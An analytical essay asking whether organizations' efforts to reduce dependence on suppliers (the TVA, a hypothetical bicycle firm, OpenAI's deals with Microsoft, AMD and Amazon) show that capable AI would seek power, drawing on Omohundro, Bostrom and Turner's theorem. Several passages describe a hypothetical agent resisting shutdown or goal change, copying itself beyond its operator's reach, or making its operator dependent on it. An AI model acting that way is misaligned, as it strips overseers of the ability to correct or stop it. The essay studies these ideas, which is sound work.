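# Organizations that reduce their dependence on others, and whether they show that capable AI would seek power

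## What dependence, autonomy and power mean for organizations and for AI

The central claim of resource dependence theory is that outsiders who control what an organization needs, such as suppliers, lenders, large customers and government agencies, gain influence over how it acts, and that organizations try to reduce that influence. The standard statement of the theory is Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Instrumental convergence is the thesis that goal-directed agents, including AI systems, would find many of the same things useful even if their goals were very different. These include staying in operation and acquiring resources. Many worries about advanced AI rest on this thesis. The two ideas developed in separate literatures, but they are similar. If organizations do try to free themselves from those they depend on, is that evidence that capable AI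 systems would try to do the same?

A bicycle firm that buys all its gears from one manufacturer can do little if that manufacturer raises its prices or serves a rival first. Resource dependence theory predicts that the firm's managers will try to reduce this dependence by finding a second source, making gears themselves, stockpiling them or offering the manufacturer a seat on the board. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent set to search for better battery materials might similarly depend on computers that its operator rents. The operator can stop paying the rent, switch the agent off or give it other work. If instrumental convergence is right, a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to acquire computing power that the operator cannot take away, because it needs computing power to find the materials.

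Researchers who study organizations and those who study AI mean different things by "power". Whether we can learn anything about the battery agent from the bicycle firm depends partly on that difference.

### Dependence and power over another

Resource dependence theory took its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, not of either one alone. He objected to calling people or groups "powerful" and ranking them accordingly. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so saying that someone has power is meaningless unless we also say over whom.

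Emerson built the idea from dependence. A depends more on B when A cares more about goals that B can help or hinder, and less when A can more easily achieve those goals elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere also matters, so a second gear maker whose product would force the bicycle firm to redesign its frames is only a partial alternative. In one of Emerson's examples, a home builder who needs a loan depends more on a lender as the desire for the house grows, and less as other lenders become available. Emerson gave only the direction of each effect, because he thought exactly how the two combine was a matter for empirical study.

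B's power over A is then the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. It exists as a potential even if B never makes a demand. Emerson equated it with A's dependence on B, and since dependence can run both ways he wrote the relation as a pair of equations, where $P_{ab}$ is A's power over B and $D_{ba}$ is B's dependence on A:

$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$

$P_{ba} = D_{ab}$

The power imbalance is the difference between $D_{ab}$ and $D_{ba}$. Their sum is the mutual dependence, which measures how much power the two sides have over each other even when that power is equal. Two casual friends and two people whose whole lives are bound up together may both be perfectly balanced pairs, but the people in the second pair have much more power over each other.

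Pfeffer and Salancik applied this scheme to whole organizations. According to *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013), a review of how researchers have used the theory, the two added little to the concept of power itself but specified which resources matter most between organizations: money and physical goods, information, and social legitimacy. They also identified three determinants of dependence, which Jaquette sets out in the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*.

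The first determinant of dependence is the importance of the resource, which has two components. Magnitude is the share of an organization's inputs or outputs that the exchange accounts for. Steel, for example, makes up a larger share of a carmaker's inputs than of a computer maker's. Criticality is whether the organization could keep going without the resource. An office may spend very little on electricity and still have to close if the supply fails. The second determinant is the discretion of whoever holds the resource. Every organization needs electricity, but the power company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so it has less control over its customers than their need would suggest. The third determinant is the lack of alternatives.

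By these criteria, the battery agent is extremely dependent on its operator. It can do nothing without computing power, it has no other lawful source, and the operator has almost complete discretion over the supply. No rule obliges the operator to keep the agent running, whereas the office can count on its electricity. The operator's discretion is a large part of what people mean by human control of an AI system.

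Pfeffer and Salancik added a qualification that matters for both organizations and AI. An organization that needs something badly has no problem while the supply is stable and ample, but it becomes vulnerable when the supply might stop. Their theory is therefore about needing things that others might refuse to provide, and it doesn't claim that organizations dislike needing things.

### What the theory predicts about organizations

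Pfeffer and Salancik, as quoted by Wry and colleagues, described management's task as securing the "continued support and survival of the organization". The task is hard because outsiders want incompatible things. A university that satisfies its largest donor may offend the legislature that pays for its buildings, and an organization that gave in to every demand would not last. Autonomy is therefore valuable because it lets an organization decide how to use its own resources without regard to outsiders' demands.

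Pfeffer and Salancik wanted to explain both when organizations comply with outside influence and when they try to avoid it. They did not predict that organizations seek autonomy regardless of the consequences, and they were clear that an organization that ignored its environment would fail. A firm can therefore do what its main customer asks without contradicting the theory. It would count against the theory if a firm had a cheap and safe way to become less dependent on a demanding customer and its managers saw no reason to take it.

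Some of the work that the theory drew on described more aggressive aims. Wry and colleagues find an unstated assumption in one 1967 model that leaders want above all to avoid depending on others and to make others depend on them. An organization could have either aim without the other.

Pfeffer and Salancik denied that organizations have goals, which matters for any comparison with AI. They saw an organization as a shifting set of coalitions, each pursuing its own interests, with most influence going to the groups that bring in the resources that are hardest to replace. On this view, an organization survives as long as enough people find the arrangement worth supporting, and its survival does not have to be derived from some further purpose of the organization as a whole.

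### Instrumental convergence

The AI argument starts instead with a goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with all sorts of aims do so because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with nearly all of those aims.

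In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the argument. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later set out the reasoning as a series of conditionals. If being off means playing no chess, the robot should try to stay on. If more resources mean better chess, it should try to get more resources. If a change of goal means less chess, it should resist the change. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, mentions computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, as useful resources. The argument does not assume that anyone programmed the robot to care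 about money or survival, and it depends little on the goal being chess.

Bostrom's formulation is more careful and has become the usual one. He argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that places no value on its own existence would have reason to preserve itself if its goal extends some way into the future, because it can usually do more for that goal if it still exists.

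The "therefore" holds only if the agent recognizes that something would be useful and nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit. Bostrom thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize what is useful. He acknowledges that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it, or for agents that compete with others of similar strength. Both descriptions fit the bicycle firm fairly well. He expects unlimited acquisition in the case of a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and no firm has ever been in that position.

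Neither author uses Emerson's vocabulary, but their arguments can easily be restated in terms of dependence. An operator who can switch an agent off, retrain it or withhold its computing power can take away almost everything on Bostrom's list. An agent with reasons to protect those things has at least some reason to reduce the operator's ability to do so.

### Power as capacity

When writers on AI say that a system might "seek power", they usually mean power as a capacity rather than Emerson's relation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power as the ability to influence outcomes. An agent has more of it when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or make them more probable. Money, energy and computing power count as sources of power because they help with nearly any goal, and so does survival, because a destroyed agent can bring about nothing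 further. Theorems about AI use the word in this sense, to describe how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever it may turn out to want.

Tarsney's notion of power is also very close to the one Emerson rejected. Emerson argued that a general theory of power should exclude skills and possessions such as wealth, because their value varies from one relation to the next. He thought that "generalized power", taken literally, was probably meaningless. Evidence that firms gain or lose power in Emerson's sense therefore does not by itself show that they gain or lose it in Tarsney's.

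A person can have absolute power without disempowering anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that the rest would go along with any topping one of them proposed. Each has absolute power as capacity, because each can bring about any pizza, and nobody has lost anything by it. He grants that this changes once people want different outcomes and will not defer, since one person can then get their way only if the others cannot stop them. He leaves open when seeking power for oneself also means disempowering others.

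The pizza case also applies to the battery agent. If its operator approves every request for more computing power, the agent has great capacity but remains entirely dependent. It has a reason to change the arrangement only if it expects that the operator might one day refuse. Pfeffer and Salancik set the same condition for vulnerability in organizations.

### Escaping control without gaining it

An agent can gain autonomy by escaping other people's control without gaining any control over them. Emerson's equations show how. Suppose the bicycle firm's dependence on the gear maker is 8 on an arbitrary scale, and the gear maker's dependence on the firm is 3. The gear maker then has a power advantage of 5. If the firm finds a second supplier and its dependence drops to 3, the imbalance disappears, but the firm has no more power over the gear maker than before. It probably has less, because the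 gear maker now gets fewer orders from the firm and so has less to lose. Alternatively, the firm could stay just as dependent but become the gear maker's largest customer, raising the gear maker's dependence to 8. That also removes the imbalance, but it leaves each company with a lot of power over the other.

Emerson listed four ways to correct an imbalance. Two lower the weaker party's own dependence. It can care less about what the stronger party offers, or find it elsewhere. The other two raise the stronger party's dependence, which means they create power over it. The weaker party can give the stronger one more reason to value the relationship, or close off its alternatives, typically by joining forces with others in the same position.

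An AI agent could gain either autonomy or power without the other. If the battery agent copied itself to a computer that its operator did not control, the operator could no longer stop it by cutting off the rented machines, but the agent would have no new means of making the operator do anything. If instead the agent became the only thing that understood the operator's research records, it would have power over the operator in Emerson's sense, because the operator would hesitate to switch it off while remaining able to do so. An escape would be serious for the operator even if no domination followed, because the operator could no longer correct an agent that was doing the wrong thing.

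### Three answers

No published work appears to compare the two theories in full, so the case for each possible answer must draw on work that is mostly about one theory or the other.

One answer is that organizations support the AI argument. They are capable and pursue many different ends, so if they nonetheless tend to protect their survival and reduce their dependence on outsiders, that is roughly the pattern instrumental convergence predicts. Omohundro wrote that his drives apply to companies and committees as well, and the slides for the talk *Minds Making Minds* (2011) include the remark "Nothing special about AI here". The behavior of companies can therefore count for or against his thesis, although saying that the thesis covers them is not the same as offering them as evidence for it.

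Another answer is that organizations are evidence against the argument that capable AI would seek power. Firms have had ample opportunity to seek resources and escape control, yet most still buy from suppliers, obey regulators and answer to owners. If dependence is often cheaper than independence, or if outsiders can usually restrain a capable organization, this record might be a reason to worry less about AI.

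The remaining answer is that organizations provide little evidence either way. They consist of people, who want security and status, and markets eliminate the firms that fail. An AI system gets its goals, if it has any, from training. Similar behavior could therefore have quite different causes, and the bicycle firm's search for a second gear maker would not help us predict what the battery agent would do about its computers.

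## How organizations reduce dependence

The bicycle firm could become less dependent on its gear maker by finding a second supplier, stocking gears, giving the gear maker a seat on its board, or building its own gear factory. Each option costs money or limits the firm's freedom, and each makes the firm rely on something new. The firm gains only if the new dependence is easier to manage than the old one.

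Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, ranked the tactics that Pfeffer and Salancik had described from least to most constraining. They summarized the theory as advice to managers to use the least constraining tactic that will protect the organization's autonomy. They did not define "constraining", but the lecture notes *The problem of dependence* take it to mean having to engage in dealings that one cannot control. The least constraining tactics are finding alternative suppliers and growing larger, because both leave the firm free of entanglements with other organizations. Joining a trade association is somewhat more constraining, followed by forming an alliance or joint venture with the company one depends on, then cooptation, and finally buying that company outright.

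An organization wants its partners to behave predictably, but the arrangements that make them predictable also take away some of its own discretion, so managers can't simply pick the tactic that offers the most security. Pfeffer and Salancik describe this dilemma in a passage that Scott and Davis quote in their textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*

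### Diversification

Diversification reduces the firm's dependence by giving it an alternative supplier, though it needs gears as much as ever. The first gear maker now risks losing orders if it raises its prices, and the firm can keep some of its production going if that company's factory burns down.

A second supplier protects the firm more if the two suppliers fail for different reasons. A single supplier that fails to deliver in 10% of years leaves the firm without gears in those years. Adding a second, equally reliable supplier whose failures are independent of the first's reduces this to 1% of years (0.1 × 0.1).

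Now suppose that half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared shock, such as the closure of a steel mill that both of them buy from. The shock strikes in 5% of years and stops both. For each supplier's total risk to stay at 10%, it must fail for reasons of its own in a fraction $q$ of the remaining years:

$0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10$, so $q \approx 0.053$

Both suppliers fail either when the shock strikes or when it does not and each happens to fail separately:

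$0.05 + 0.95q^2 \approx 0.053$

The firm therefore loses its whole supply in about 5.3% of years, more than five times as often as it would if the failures were independent. The second supplier still roughly halves the risk. A third would hardly help, because all three would fail together in just over 5% of years. The firm now depends less on one gear maker, but it still depends on a steel mill it has never dealt with and may not know about.

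With two independent suppliers, at least one fails in 19% of years, so the firm faces shortages nearly twice as often, although they are usually milder. The firm may also lose a bulk discount because its orders are smaller, and it has to test the second company's gears and perhaps redesign its frames. For specialized parts, this can rule the tactic out. Scott and Davis give the example of General Motors, which relied on Fisher Body for car bodies. General Motors might have cultivated other body makers, but few companies can readily supply something so specialized.

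Diversification can also mean going into new lines of business. A firm that sells most of its output to one customer may buy companies in fields where that customer has no influence. That customer then accounts for a smaller share of the firm's sales. In the 1960s ITT, an electronics manufacturer, bought a car rental company, a hotel chain, a bakery and a home builder, among others.

The record of such purchases is poor. Scott and Davis cite a 1987 finding by the economist Michael Porter that diversifying firms later disposed of three quarters of what they had acquired. According to Davis and Cobb, organizations that had diversified in the 1960s and 1970s were also very likely to face takeovers in the 1980s, when buyers took over and sometimes broke up nearly a third of the largest American companies. Managers who had diversified to depend less on a few customers could thus lose their companies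 if shareholders were willing to sell.

### Stockpiling

The sociologist James Thompson gave the standard account of stockpiling in *Organizations in Action* (1967), one of the books that resource dependence theory drew on. In Thompson's view, every organization has a technical core, the part that does its main work, such as a factory's assembly line. The core works best when materials arrive and products leave at a steady rate, but suppliers and customers are rarely that steady. Organizations therefore protect the core with buffers. They buy materials when they are available, store them and feed them into production evenly, and they keep finished goods in a warehouse so that production doesn't have to follow every change in demand. Thompson also counted scheduled maintenance as buffering because it prevents sudden breakdowns.

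A stockpile makes a resource less critical for a while. Say the bicycle firm uses 1,000 sets of gears a month and stores 3,000. If its supplier stops delivering, the firm has three months to settle the dispute or find another source. That is enough if a replacement can start delivering in two months. But if a new supplier needs six months to set up its machines, the firm will still have to close for three months, and a gear maker that knows the size of the stock can wait for it to run out.

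The stockpile takes up warehouse space and ties up money that the firm could have used elsewhere. The stock may also go out of date, and Thompson saw the classic difficulty as holding enough to meet every need without being left with useless goods when needs change. If the firm borrows to buy the gears, it now depends on a lender. It also has to build up and replenish the stock, usually from the supplier it is worried about, so a stockpile protects it better against an interruption than against a permanent refusal to sell.

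Davis and Cobb leave stockpiling out of their ranking of ways to reduce dependence. By their criterion it would come near the beginning, since a firm that can pay for extra supplies doesn't have to give anyone a say in how it operates. But some resources can't be stored, such as a consultant's time or time on a rented computer. Cash is the most flexible stockpile because it can buy almost any replacement, though researchers disagree about why firms hold so much of it.

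### Cooptation

Cooptation gives a powerful outsider a place or stake inside the organization in return for support. It mainly affects the outsider's discretion. A lender with a seat on the board can still refuse a loan, but has more to lose if the organization fails. In Emerson's terms, the organization has made the stronger party more dependent on it while its own dependence stays much the same, so their mutual dependence rises. Davis and Cobb give two examples: a start-up that puts a venture capitalist on its board to keep investment coming, and a company reliant on government contracts that recruits former senators.

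The idea comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the authority in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity, produce fertilizer and develop one of the poorest parts of the United States. People in the region were suspicious of federal power, and private electricity companies wanted to stop the authority. Its leaders said they would work through local institutions, a policy they called the "grass roots" approach.

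In agriculture, this meant handing much of the program to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which sent advisers to farms across the valley. These services had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. The advisers helped decide which farmers would test the authority's fertilizer. People loyal to the colleges also ran the authority's own agricultural department, where they could influence decisions well beyond farming.

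In return, farm leaders who might have fought the authority defended it in Washington. Selznick thought that this helped to protect its electricity program, which mattered most to some of its directors. But the authority made large concessions. It had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them for public use. After the agricultural group objected, it bought little more than it needed for the reservoirs, so private owners got much of the benefit of the new shoreline. It also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including the Soil Conservation Service, which it helped keep out of the valley, and the Farm Security Administration, which served poor farmers and tenants. Its own farm program did little for tenants and largely passed over the colleges for Black students.

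Selznick distinguished two forms of cooptation. In formal cooptation, an organization gives outsiders visible positions and some of the work but little influence over policy, as the authority did with many of the local citizens' associations it set up. In informal cooptation, it gives real influence, often unannounced, to people who could otherwise do it serious harm. The farm interests got this kind of influence. The more an organization needs protection from an outsider, the more it is likely to have to give up, because a powerful outsider has little reason to accept an empty title.

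This is one case, and Selznick could not observe what would have happened if the authority had refused. It might have kept its land policy and lost its funding. But the authority clearly became newly dependent on the farm interests. Davis and Cobb, following Selznick, describe the exchange as "trading sovereignty for support". Once that support mattered to the authority's survival, it had to take the farm interests' side in disputes unrelated to dams.

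Companies have been wary of giving suppliers this much access. Scott and Davis report that fewer than 5% of large American corporations in the 1990s had an executive of a major supplier or buyer on the board. If the bicycle firm gave the gear maker a board seat, the gear maker's director would learn how badly the firm needed gears just before the two companies negotiated a price.

### Vertical integration

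The bicycle firm can avoid that negotiation through vertical integration, by buying the gear maker or building its own gear factory. The firm still needs gears, and there may be no more gear makers than before, but no outside company can now withhold gears from it.

Davis and Cobb put outright purchase at the most constraining end of their ranking. Owners can tell a subsidiary what to do, but they can't easily walk away from it. If another company develops better gears, a bicycle maker that has bought its gear supplier still has a factory to pay for, and if bicycle sales fall, it has idle workers as well as unsold bicycles. Scott and Davis expect merger to be a last resort because it is expensive and commits the buyer so heavily. They add that organizations turn to cooptation when a merger is illegal or too expensive. Economists often explain such purchases by lower costs rather than a wish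 for control.

Integration also moves dependence further up the supply chain. A firm that makes its own gears needs steel, machine tools and people who know how to cut gears, and it may need a bank to finance the factory. In the United States, the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950 limited mergers between suppliers and their customers as well as between competitors, so a firm that wanted to end its dependence on a supplier by buying it could have to satisfy the government.

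Some firms make part of what they need and buy the rest. The bicycle firm might produce a fifth of its gears, enough to learn what they cost to make and to credibly threaten to make more. It would gain bargaining power without financing a factory large enough for all its needs, but it would still depend on the gear maker for most of its supply.

### OpenAI and its suppliers

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has tried some version of all four tactics since 2019. People negotiated its contracts, so the contracts are evidence about how a company behaves, not how AI systems do. Its main need is computing power, which it mostly rents from cloud providers, companies that own large data centers and sell access to them.

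OpenAI's first big agreement made it more dependent on one supplier. GeekWire reported that OpenAI had used both Microsoft's and Google's cloud services until July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". It could have raised money by building a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal eased its shortage of capital and spared it, for a time, from having to please customers, in exchange for giving up its other sources of computing.

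OpenAI regained the freedom to use other suppliers in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive claim on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity before turning to a rival (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also said that it had "approved" OpenAI's building of additional capacity, mainly for research and for training models. A company that needs its supplier's approval to find another source is about as dependent as Emerson's definition allows. As part of the same agreement, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

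The right of first refusal ended that October. In the same contract, perhaps in return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake in the company at about 27%, worth some $135 billion. Microsoft also became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) alone or with other partners.

OpenAI was by then buying from many suppliers. In October 2025 it agreed to use several generations of chips from AMD, which competes with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. According to OpenAI, AMD also granted it a warrant, which is a right to acquire shares on set terms, for up to 160 million AMD shares. The right takes effect in stages as OpenAI deploys more chips, starting with the first gigawatt. Companies describe large data centers by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear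 reactor. The deal gave OpenAI an alternative to Nvidia and a possible stake in AMD, but OpenAI can acquire all the shares only if it keeps using AMD's products.

OpenAI's largest step away from Microsoft was a deal with Amazon in February 2026. OpenAI committed to using 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Open Magazine's *OpenAI and Amazon Announce $50 Billion Deal to Scale Enterprise AI* reported that the two companies expanded an existing $38 billion agreement by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI (2026) also made Amazon the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, its product for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI therefore loosened one exclusive arrangement by entering another. Microsoft publicly disputed the terms and, according to a Reuters report cited by Marketing Edge, considered legal action.

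A new agreement in April 2026 settled the matter, and its terms are the latest that the two companies have announced. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) kept a good deal, however:

- It remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.
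- Its license runs through 2032.
- OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*, put that share at a fifth.
- It no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described as the price of ending exclusivity.

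It is hard to tell how much of this came from a wish for independence. OpenAI's need for computing was growing so fast that it might have wanted more suppliers even if it had been happy with Microsoft. But the April agreement also changed where OpenAI could sell, which a shortage of computers does not explain. Marketing Edge reported that OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, had told staff that month that the partnership limited the company's ability to reach business customers, a complaint about an outsider's control over how OpenAI could use what it already had.

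OpenAI has continued to add suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that OpenAI planned to buy Google's TPU AI chips. In November, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, it took 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity for six years from TensorWave, a smaller cloud company. Like the two gear makers, these suppliers share a source of risk, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced AI chips. OpenAI is therefore better protected against a dispute with any one of those four companies than against a stoppage in Taiwan.

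Stockpiling helps OpenAI less, since unused computing time can't be stored. The nearest substitutes are money and reserved capacity. OpenAI raised $110 billion in its February 2026 investment round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to ABI Research. Amazon said it would invest only $15 billion of this at first, and the other $35 billion when certain conditions were met. Reserved capacity remains in a supplier's buildings, so it protects OpenAI only as long as the supplier honors the contract.

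The same investments are a form of cooptation. Like Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now own part of OpenAI, which is also their customer. All three lose money if OpenAI fails, and they gain an owner's interest in what it does. OpenAI, in turn, has to spend a great deal with its investors. In AMD's case, the customer acquires an interest in the supplier, through OpenAI's right to AMD shares.

OpenAI has gone least far with vertical integration. In October 2025 it announced a plan with the chip company Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI chips designed by OpenAI. That would reduce its reliance on Nvidia's designs, but it would need Broadcom to help develop the chips and a manufacturer to make them. OpenAI owned very little of its infrastructure in mid-2026. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that it had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending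 in a quarter. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that it leased the campus from a SoftBank company that August. Renting saved OpenAI an enormous amount of capital, but left its landlord and cloud providers in possession of the machines it runs on.

By November 2026 OpenAI had signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) in the AI stock newsletter AIStockWire. The figure takes contracts at face value and includes some maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. Two suppliers accounted for three quarters of the total, with about $300 billion going to the cloud company Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. For $688 billion of the contracts, no public document states whether OpenAI can cancel. If it can't, it has gained alternatives to Microsoft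 partly by giving up the freedom to decide later how much computing to buy.

Microsoft has also come to depend more on OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) found that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. Microsoft would therefore lose a lot of revenue if it cut OpenAI off, which gives OpenAI power over it in Emerson's sense. But Microsoft can still use its license in ways that OpenAI dislikes. In November 2026 it was close to selling the Chinese company ByteDance roughly $500 million of additional cloud services, mainly for access to OpenAI's models. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*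 reported that the deal annoyed OpenAI.

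## The case that organizations support the AI argument

A federal dam builder and an AI company have little in common, but the Tennessee Valley Authority and OpenAI both gave powerful outsiders a stake in their success in order to secure what they needed. If organizations do this because it helps with almost any purpose, capable AI agents would have the same reason to do it, whatever their goals. The argument draws on separate work about organizations and about AI, and it has four steps:

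1. Organizations with different purposes use the same few tactics to reduce their dependence on outsiders. (Observed, mainly in case studies.)
2. They do so because the tactics serve those purposes, and nobody has to make autonomy a purpose of its own. (Inferred.)
3. They do so although they plan imperfectly, so the tendency does not require a perfectly rational agent. (The poor planning is an observation, and the conclusion is an inference.)
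4. More capable agents that face similar constraints would do it too. (Assumed.)

### What organizations contribute

Organizations with very different purposes sometimes deal with powerful outsiders in similar ways. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams, let farm leaders influence its land policy; start-ups put venture capitalists on their boards; and OpenAI sold shares to companies that supply its computers. If the value of autonomy depended heavily on what an organization was for, their methods would probably differ more. But writers choose such cases because they illustrate the tactics well, so the cases don't show how common the similarity is. Larger studies are needed to find out whether charities and government agencies use these tactics as regularly as firms do.

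The leaders of the Tennessee Valley Authority dealt with the farm lobby because it could have stopped them from building dams and selling electricity, not because Congress had made independence from the lobby a goal. Omohundro similarly argued that a chess robot would seek resources because they would help it play chess, although nobody had programmed it to seek them. In organizations, though, we have to infer the motive. We can see that a tactic serves an organization's purpose, but the managers who chose it may have been protecting their own jobs.

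The argument can still be made if organizations have no goals, as Pfeffer and Salancik hold, because autonomy can serve the purposes of the groups inside them. A university's physicists and its football coaches want to spend its money on different things, but both would rather not have a donor decide for them. Whichever group has the most influence therefore has a reason to want the university to control its own budget.

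Organizations also make many mistakes. Porter found that diversifying firms later disposed of most of the unrelated businesses they had bought. This fallibility helps the argument in one way, because the best-known theorems about AI and power describe agents that always choose optimally, and no real agent does. Companies pursue autonomy despite their mistakes, which suggests that an agent doesn't have to be a perfect planner to have reason to value it.

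Managers' mistakes could also count against the argument. Managers may have bought so many companies because they overestimated the benefits, in which case a better planner would have bought fewer. Organizations are therefore better evidence about tactics that usually succeed than about tactics that managers later regret.

### An exclusive contract or three open choices

A calculation shows why agents with very different goals might all want to keep their options open. Suppose the bicycle firm can either sign an exclusive contract with one gear maker or stay free to choose among three others. The contract leads to one outcome, while staying free lets the firm pick the best of three. We know nothing about what the firm wants, which could be anything from a lower price to a particular color, so we give each of the four outcomes an independent random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally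 likely.

Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best of the four. Open sourcing allows three of them, so it includes the best one 75% of the time. It also has the higher expected value, because the highest of $n$ such random values averages $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.75 for three outcomes and 0.5 for the contract's single outcome.

So far, keeping the choice open has cost nothing. In practice the firm would lose a discount and have to test more gears. If these costs come to $c$ on the same scale, open sourcing is worthwhile only when the best of the three outcomes beats the contract by more than $c$. Writing $m$ for the value of that best outcome, the probability is:

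$P = \int_c^1 (m - c)\,3m^2\,dm = \frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$

Open sourcing is better about 65% of the time at a cost of 0.1, but only about 50% of the time at a cost of 0.25, where the two expected values are also equal. At the higher cost, a firm with unknown goals is about as likely to sign the contract as to refuse it. Freedom is still useful to the firm in the sense that it would take the three choices if they cost nothing, but we can no longer predict that it will accept the cost of getting them.

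The calculation assumes that the firm can tell which outcome is best. If the firm picked one of the three gear makers at random, it would get 0.5 on average, no more than under the contract. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes differ. If all three makers resell gears from the same factory, the three outcomes have the same value, and open sourcing is better only half the time even when it costs nothing.

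### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represent an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that bring the agent the greatest total reward after discounting.

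They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could expect to get from there if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state $s$ when its reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. If the bicycle firm stays forever with the outcome it picks, its power before choosing is 1/2 with one outcome available, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. The formula measures power as capacity. The gear makers count only as part of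 the firm's surroundings, and the formula does not measure what the firm could make them do.

The theorem about behavior concerns an agent choosing between two branches, each of which it can reach only by choosing it now. One branch contains a copy of everything on the other, and possibly more. For any reward function, the larger branch is optimal under at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards to different states as the smaller one.

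The proof swaps rewards between outcomes. Suppose the contract is worth 0.9 to the firm and the three open outcomes are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the firm should sign. If we swap the 0.9 and the 0.6, it should refuse. Swapping those two outcomes' values turns every assignment that favors the contract into one that favors open sourcing, but some assignments favor open sourcing both before and after the swap. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers, 18 favor open sourcing and six favor the contract, which gives 75% again without assuming that the values are uniformly distributed.

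Shutdown is an extreme case of a small branch, because the agent can usually never leave it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If only the scoring changes, most scoring rules still make it optimal to avoid being caught immediately, since a living player can end up in thousands of situations and a dead player stays in one. This holds for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a long enough view would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

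Even in this model, the choice that gives more power is not always the better one. In one example, an agent can go to a position from which it can reach three final states, or take a more direct route to one from which it can reach only two of them. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, the powers of the two positions are 3/4 and 2/3, but the less powerful position is the optimal choice two thirds of the time. The bicycle firm might face a similar choice. A broker who can get gears from any of three makers gives the firm more power than a trade fair where two of them have stalls, but the fair is quicker whenever one of those two is the right supplier.

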